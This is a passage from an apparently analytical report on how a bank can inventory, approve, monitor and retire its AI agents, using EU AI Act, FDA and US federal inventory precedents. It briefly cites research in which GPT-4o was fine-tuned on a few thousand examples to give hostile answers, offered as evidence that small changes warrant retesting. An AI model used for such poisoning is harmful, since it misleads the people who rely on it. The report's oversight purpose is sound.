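An agent that investigates complex complaints might start about eight helpers for each complaint, to read different documents. At 3,000 complaints a month, it would create 24,000 helpers, each lasting a few minutes. The helpers have the same owner as the agent, use part of its access and can't be reached from outside, so under the rule, the agent and all its helpers share one entry. For the same reason, the home assistant that Arbel and colleagues imagined would share one entry with its seventeen copies.

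That entry should describe the instructions and rights that helpers receive, and whether helpers may create more helpers. If each can start five, three generations produce 155 helpers (5 + 25 + 125), all spending money on the same complaint. If a helper requests a right that its parent doesn't have, the access system should refuse until somebody has registered that type of helper. Each type needs only one entry, however many copies run.

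An owner could try to exploit the rule by running ten unrelated agents under one login and registering them as one. This would usually be visible from the entry points, since staff or customers start each agent separately. The bank should also ban shared logins for agents, as it does for employees.

Two people who apply the rule should usually agree, because they can look up the owner in the staff directory, the credential in the access system and the entry points in the software's configuration. They may still disagree about a vendor's product with hidden sub-agents, which the bank can treat as one agent with one supplier and mark as having an unknown internal structure.

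### Matching detail to materiality

Linked records could become too many for a bank to maintain. Just 25 agents have 103 records and 250 links, so ASIFMA's worry about an unmanageable inventory seems reasonable.

The bank can reduce the work by requiring less information about low-stakes agents. This fits the approach in Singapore, where respondents to MAS's consultation strongly supported rules in proportion to risk, as Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The hours below are illustrative.

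| Tier | Which agents | What the agent record holds | Agents | Hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Help staff with drafts and searches | Identifier, owner, use case, permissions, links to weights and sub-agents | 12 | 1 |
| Standard | Write to customers or inform decisions about them | The above, plus all other links, settings, human checks and last test | 8 | 6 |
| Full | Pay money or refuse customers without a person deciding | Every field, plus the maximum loss and a tested way to stop the agent | 5 | 20 |

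The agent records would take 160 hours (12 + 48 + 100). If the 78 component records average two hours each, they add 156 hours, for a total of 316, or about two months' work for one person. Full records for all 25 agents would take 500 hours and bring the total to 656, so the tiers roughly halve the work.

A bank recovers some of the hours it spent building the inventory the first time a vendor changes its model's weights. Without the inventory, the bank might not know which agents were affected and might test all 25 instead of 17. If an average test takes 20 hours, the eight unnecessary tests would take 160 hours, about half the time needed to build the inventory. Asking the 25 owners would take less time, but an owner who bought an agent from a vendor may not know which model it runs on.

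Dutta and Moharir offer some evidence that people can fill in such records. They filled in one for each of their 13 open-source agents, and for all three types of agent they studied, an average of more than 75% of the fields in each group had an answer. Records for closed commercial products would be harder to fill in, but a bank can look up facts about its own agents that outsiders can't see, including the owner and the refund limit.

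The tiers should depend on plain facts, such as whether an agent can make payments. Dutta and Moharir also calculated a risk score from autonomy, tools, data and other factors, then checked it against a second formula. The two formulas ranked the agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but put only six of the 13 (46%) in the same risk band. Dutta and Moharir recommend using the score to decide which agents to review first. If a bank used it to set tiers, owners would have good reason to argue about the formula.

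IF4IT instead phases in fields as the organisation gains experience, in stages called crawl, walk and run. The first stage includes the name of the underlying model, and the second adds its version. The second stage is too late for an agent that pays refunds, because a tester needs the version to know whether last month's results still apply. The bank would do better to complete every field in the five full records first and add the other records over the following months.

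A short record must still list the agent's permissions accurately, because they determine whether the agent belongs in the tier that needs only a short record. The bank could have the access system fill in the permissions field every night. If an agent gained the right to make payments, the bank would then see the next morning that its record was missing required information.

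## Tracking changes and finding unregistered agents

An inventory goes out of date when registered agents change after approval and when employees start new agents without telling anyone. A bank has to decide which changes need fresh approval. Regulators have already written rules for deciding this for high-risk AI, medical software and bank models.

### When the EU treats a changed system as new

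Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. If somebody later makes a "substantial modification", the Act treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that the provider had assessed, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies.

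A customer that makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties. A bank that bought a credit-scoring agent and substantially modified it could therefore become responsible for the new assessment. The test doesn't apply to the dispute agent, because settling card disputes isn't a high-risk use, but a bank can still choose to use it.

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The HR department then starts using it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance data and performance reviews, and adds a feature that judges video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification. It finds four smaller changes harder to classify:

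- using the software for every job the retailer advertises
- retraining it on the latest twelve months of applications
- changing the scoring weights and the cut-off in the vendor's settings screen
- accepting a vendor's update that replaces the underlying language model

Changing the cut-off alters no code and no training data, but different people may lose their chance of an interview.

Whether a change counts as a substantial modification under the EU AI Act depends partly on what the original assessment anticipated, so providers have a reason to describe future changes broadly. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed these descriptions must be. Recital 128 of the Act lists a new operating system or software architecture as changes that may affect compliance, but these examples give little guidance on rewritten prompts. In June 2026,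 the European Commission's AI Office was still working on guidelines.

CERRE wants those guidelines to include examples that engineers can use, and it proposes sorting changes by where they occur: the model, the surrounding system (tools, data sources, scaffold and prompts), the safeguards or human oversight. Changes in human oversight are easy to overlook because they may leave no trace in the software. If a bank used to have two employees check each large refund and now has one, the agent is the same but a wrong payment is more likely to get through.

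### Why training compute is a poor trigger

When a company modifies someone else's general-purpose model, the European Commission (2025) asks whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, it uses a threshold of a third of the original model's training compute.

The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount because the same training data requires more computation on a larger model. It accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

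The threshold is far too high for a bank that wants to know when to retest an agent. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o give hostile answers by training it on 6,000 examples. If each example had 500 tokens, that would be 3 million tokens. For a model originally trained on 10 trillion tokens, this extra training would use about 0.00003% of the original compute, roughly a millionth of the threshold.

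The Commission's threshold is used to decide who must document a model, so a bank shouldn't treat a change as harmless just because it falls below that threshold. Even a company that crosses it usually has to document only its own modification, unless the model poses systemic risk.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical software get some changes approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, their expected impact, and how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new application for each change in it.

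The previous version of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), sets out how to handle a change:

1. The manufacturer checks whether the plan lists the change.
2. If it does, the manufacturer follows the testing method in the plan. If the device meets the criteria, the manufacturer can release the change and record it.
3. If the plan doesn't list the change, the ordinary rules apply, and they may require a new application.
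4. If the plan lists the change but the manufacturer can't follow the method, or the device fails the criteria, the manufacturer will probably need a new application.

Departing from the plan can make it illegal to sell the device. Changing the plan generally requires a new application, so a manufacturer can't just widen it when a test goes badly. The FDA Group's newsletter describes the 2025 update as removing references to Biden-era AI policy, so these steps are probably still a good guide.

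*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity, the shares of sick and healthy patients it classifies correctly. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. The manufacturer also had to show that the new version was no worse than the old one for subgroups of patients.

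Most manufacturers don't use these plans. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. A likely reason is that changes are hard to predict. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a plan to introduce the same mechanism in EU law, notes that makers of innovative devices often can't anticipate their changes when they apply.

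Banks have an easier task in one respect, because they can be fairly sure that their vendors will release new models. A bank can't predict what the next model will be like, but it can decide in advance which tests the agent must pass before switching to it.

The approval for the dispute agent could include such a plan. It might let staff reword the prompt and adopt new versions of the same vendor's model if the agent first handles 600 old complaints and wrongly pays no more than nine. An agent that wrongly pays 1% of complaints would pass about 92% of the time, while one that wrongly pays 3.4% would pass less than 1% of the time.

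The tester should regularly replace some of the 600 complaints. Otherwise staff may keep adjusting the prompt until it suits those cases, and passing the test will be poor evidence of how the agent handles new ones. Somebody outside the disputes department should approve the plan, because a plan that allowed "any change that improves performance" would cover almost any change.

### Triggers for an agent

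Bank supervisors leave more to judgement. The 2011 American guidance told banks to validate material changes before using them, but each bank had to decide which changes were material. Canada's regulator is stricter about vendors' updates, which institutions must normally validate before use.

The table applies these approaches to the dispute agent, as if it were a high-risk system under EU law.

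| Change | EU test | Pre-agreed plan | Sensible rule for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Counts if unplanned and it affects compliance | Allowed if listed and the agent passes | Full tests, with fresh approval if the change is outside the plan |
| Edited prompt | Counts if unplanned and it affects compliance, for example by unlocking new abilities | Allowed if listed and the agent passes | Quick check for a corrected phone number, full tests for a new refund rule |
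| Added tool | Likely to count if unplanned and it creates new risks | Outside the plan | Full tests, and fresh approval if the tool can change data or send messages |
| Higher refund limit | Unclear | Outside the plan | Fresh approval and a new calculation of the maximum loss |
| New use | Counts if it alters the assessed purpose | Outside the plan | New use case approval and new tests |

Raising the refund limit from $500 to $5,000 is the hardest case for the EU test. The agent's decisions may be just as accurate at the higher limit, and its purpose is still to settle card disputes. A reviewer who looked only at performance and purpose could miss that the bank might now lose ten times as much on one refund. The bank should therefore treat any increase in the agent's authority as a separate trigger for review.

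Lowering an agent's refund limit needs only a record, but removing a tool needs more, because an agent that loses its fraud check may pay more false claims.

Sometimes a change can't wait for the tests, for instance when a vendor withdraws a model at short notice. The bank can then switch models but suspend the agent's permission to pay refunds. Staff decide each refund request until the agent passes the tests, so customers still get an answer.

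### How small changes escape every trigger

An agent can change a great deal through a series of changes that are each too small to trigger a review. If the bank requires approval only when the refund limit rises by more than 10% at once, an administrator can raise it by 9% a month without approval, taking it from $500 to about $1,406 in a year.

Prompt edits can add up in the same way. If each of eight edits raises the dispute agent's error rate by 0.3 percentage points, the rate goes from 1% to 3.4%. With 3,000 complaints a month and an average wrong payment of $180, the expected loss rises from $5,400 a month to $18,360. This can happen even if everyone is careful, because a tester would have to run each version about 20,000 times to have an 80% chance of detecting one such increase.

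The remedy is to compare each new version with the last approved one, instead of with the version before it. By the eighth edit, the difference is 2.4 points, and about 580 runs of each version would give the same chance of detecting it. Every increase in the refund limit should likewise be measured from the approved $500.

CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether minor updates have added up to a substantial modification, though it warns that this would add to companies' work. It generally favours keeping routine updates out of the regime, and Microsoft and Apple were among the companies that supported its project or commented on it. For a bank, the extra work is modest. Approval for agents that pay money or refuse customers could lapse after a year or 20 prompt edits, whichever comes first.

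Changes can also be missed because they happen in a different system. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery. A second system uses the score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set the threshold for alarms after the operation. The maker of the first system improves its accuracy for elderly patients, as its change plan allows. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

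The dispute agent depends on its fraud sub-agent in this way. If the fraud team recalibrates the sub-agent to flag twice as many claims, the dispute agent may refuse honest customers more often, even when the sub-agent passes all the fraud team's own tests. The register's links show which agents use the fraud check, so the owners of those agents should hear about the change before it goes live, even if the fraud team's plan already covers it.

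A general assistant poses another problem, since nobody has assessed it for a specific purpose. In CERRE's example, a company gives all its employees the same assistant, and HR staff use it to summarise CVs. Some later ask it to compare candidates. The company never decided to use AI in hiring and has no original assessment to measure the change against. A bank can create a baseline by listing the assistant's permitted uses at registration. It can then read a sample of conversations every few months. If employees have begun using the assistant to compare job applicants, the bank can approve that use or stop it.

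### What US government inventories left out

These triggers work only for agents that the bank knows about, and the US government's experience shows how hard it is to get a complete list. A December 2020 executive order told most federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year, but it excluded AI built into common commercial products such as word processors. That gap would matter more now that office software often comes with agents.

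*Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2022) found that roughly half or more of US federal agencies had not filed an AI inventory. Some may have had no AI to list, but an outsider couldn't distinguish them from agencies that hadn't looked. A bank can avoid this by having departments with no agents confirm that in writing instead of leaving the form blank.

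The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the quality of agencies' AI inventories in its report *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). Twenty of 23 agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 gave comprehensive information on each use. The other 15 had gaps or errors in their inventories, and two inventories included items that the agencies later decided were not AI.

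Reporting has grown quickly since then. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), GAO counted 1,110 AI uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. Agencies certainly adopted more AI, but they may also have become better at listing what they already had, and the totals don't show how much of the increase came from each.

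The federal lists count use cases, so they are a weak guide to the number of agents. An entry for "answering questions from the public" could describe one agent or thirty. An auditor checking for missing agents would need a second source, such as a list of accounts.

### Surveys of unknown agents

Companies seem to have similar trouble. IF4IT's *AI Governance Is an Inventory Problem* cites a 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which more than four in five organisations said they had found an agent or automated workflow that their security or IT staff had not known about. IF4IT doesn't give the sample size or name any sponsor, so it is hard to judge how far the figure applies to other organisations. The figure also supports IF4IT's case for inventories, and IF4IT publishes guides to building them.

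The finding is less alarming than it seems because an organisation with one forgotten workflow counts the same as one with hundreds. If a company runs 40 agents and its security team has an independent 95% chance of knowing about each, there is an 87% chance that it has missed at least one (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). So four in five organisations could have found an unknown agent even if their inventories were typically 95% complete. The survey also counted automated workflows, which may not involve a language model, and this makes such discoveries more likely.

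IF4IT also cites research by the IBM Institute for Business Value, which found that only about one in five organisations keep a current and complete inventory of their AI. An inventory with one entry missing would not count as complete. Neither figure shows what share of agents is missing or whether the missing ones can move money, so a bank has to find that out for itself.

### Estimating how many agents are missing

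A bank can estimate how many agents it has missed by comparing two separate searches. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

At the illustrative bank, staff declare 20 agents. The security team then searches the credential logs for accounts that behave like agents and finds 15. Twelve agents appear on both lists, so the bank has found 23 different agents (20 + 15 − 12).

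The logs picked up 12 of the 20 declared agents, or 60%. If they also picked up 60% of all the bank's agents, the 15 agents in the logs are 60% of the total, which must be 25. In general,

estimated total = (agents on list A × agents on list B) / agents on both lists

which here is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The bank has probably missed about two.

The estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. A 95% confidence interval runs from 23 to 34 agents, so the bank could have missed none or as many as 11. Small matching errors also affect the estimate. For example, an employee may have declared a "refund helper" that appears in the logs under an account number. If the bank failed to match the two records, it would count 24 agents instead of 23, and the estimate would rise to about 27.

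The interval also assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that an agent on one list is no more likely than any other agent to be on the other. This is probably untrue, because a careful manager is more likely both to declare an agent and to request a proper account for it. Careful managers' agents then tend to appear on both lists, and careless managers' agents on neither. This makes the overlap larger than it would be if the searches were independent, so the estimate is too low.

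Some agents may have no chance of appearing on either list. If ten employees have lent agents their logins and told no one, only the employees' names appear in the logs. The bank would then have at least 33 agents, but the calculation would still give 25. A larger sample wouldn't fix this, because the same ten would be missing from it.

The estimate would instead be far too high if the bank had asked staff to declare only agents without their own account, because the two lists would hardly overlap. It is safest to treat 25 as a rough minimum unless there is a particular reason to think that the searches tended to find different agents.

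A third search works best if it looks for something different. Bills from model vendors and employees' expense claims can reveal agents that use borrowed logins, because somebody still has to pay for the model. Network records of traffic to model vendors can also reveal these agents, though they will include people using ordinary chatbots too. As with scans for spreadsheets, most of the results won't belong in the inventory.

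The bank could also choose two departments at random and search them thoroughly by interviewing staff and checking their software. If the search finds eight agents and only six of them are in the register, the register is probably less complete than the first estimate suggested. Eight agents are too few to measure its completeness precisely, but the investigators will learn why the other two were missing, for instance because a vendor switched on an agent in software the department already used.

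If the bank disciplines the first employee who admits to an unregistered agent, others will hide theirs and the next count will miss them. The bank would do better to announce a period in which anyone can register an agent without penalty, and to help them fill in the short record. An undeclared agent that can pay out money should lose that permission at once, but can regain it after testing.

### Retiring agents and their credentials

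Some agents found in a search will have no owner. IF4IT describes a typical case, in which a team builds an agent to reconcile invoices and gives it access to a finance system and a shared mailbox. Months later, the owner has changed jobs and nobody remembers the agent, but its credentials still work and it is still running.

Even a small register will soon list the wrong owner for some agents. If each owner has a 10% chance of leaving or changing jobs in a year, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 25 agents will lose its owner in that time. The bank can link the register to its staff directory so that the owner's manager gets an automatic alert when the owner leaves. If nobody takes over the agent within, for example, 30 days, an administrator should suspend its access.

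Expiring credentials are a second safeguard. If the dispute agent's access ends every six months unless its owner renews it, a forgotten agent will eventually stop. An important agent could also stop because its owner was on holiday, so the system should send several warnings and copy in a deputy.

Lack of activity is a weaker sign. An agent that prepares an annual tax report may not run for eleven months, while the forgotten invoice agent runs every day. An idle account still deserves attention, because an attacker with its credentials could use it without anybody noticing a change in its work. The bank could suspend accounts after 90 days without use and restore them when the owner asks.

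When the bank decides to retire the dispute agent, it should do the following:

1. Stop sending it new complaints, and give its open cases to staff.
2. Use the register's links to find any agents that depend on it, and warn their owners.
3. Close its accounts in every system, cancel tokens that haven't expired, and delete any scheduled job that could restart it.
4. Try the old credentials to confirm that the payment system rejects them.
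5. Mark its entry as retired, and keep the logs and prompt history for as long as customers can challenge its decisions.

Staff should keep the retired entry instead of deleting it. If a customer complains in March about a refund that the agent refused in January, an investigator will need to know which prompt and model the agent was using. The entry also helps if the agent's old account shows new activity, because the security team can see immediately that the account should be closed.

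Retiring the dispute agent requires a separate decision about each of its sub-agents. The refund payer has its own account in the payment system, which would stay open after the dispute agent's accounts were closed. The refund payer works only for the dispute agent, so it should be retired too. The fraud check also has its own login, but two other agents rely on the fraud check and couldn't screen claims if that login were closed.
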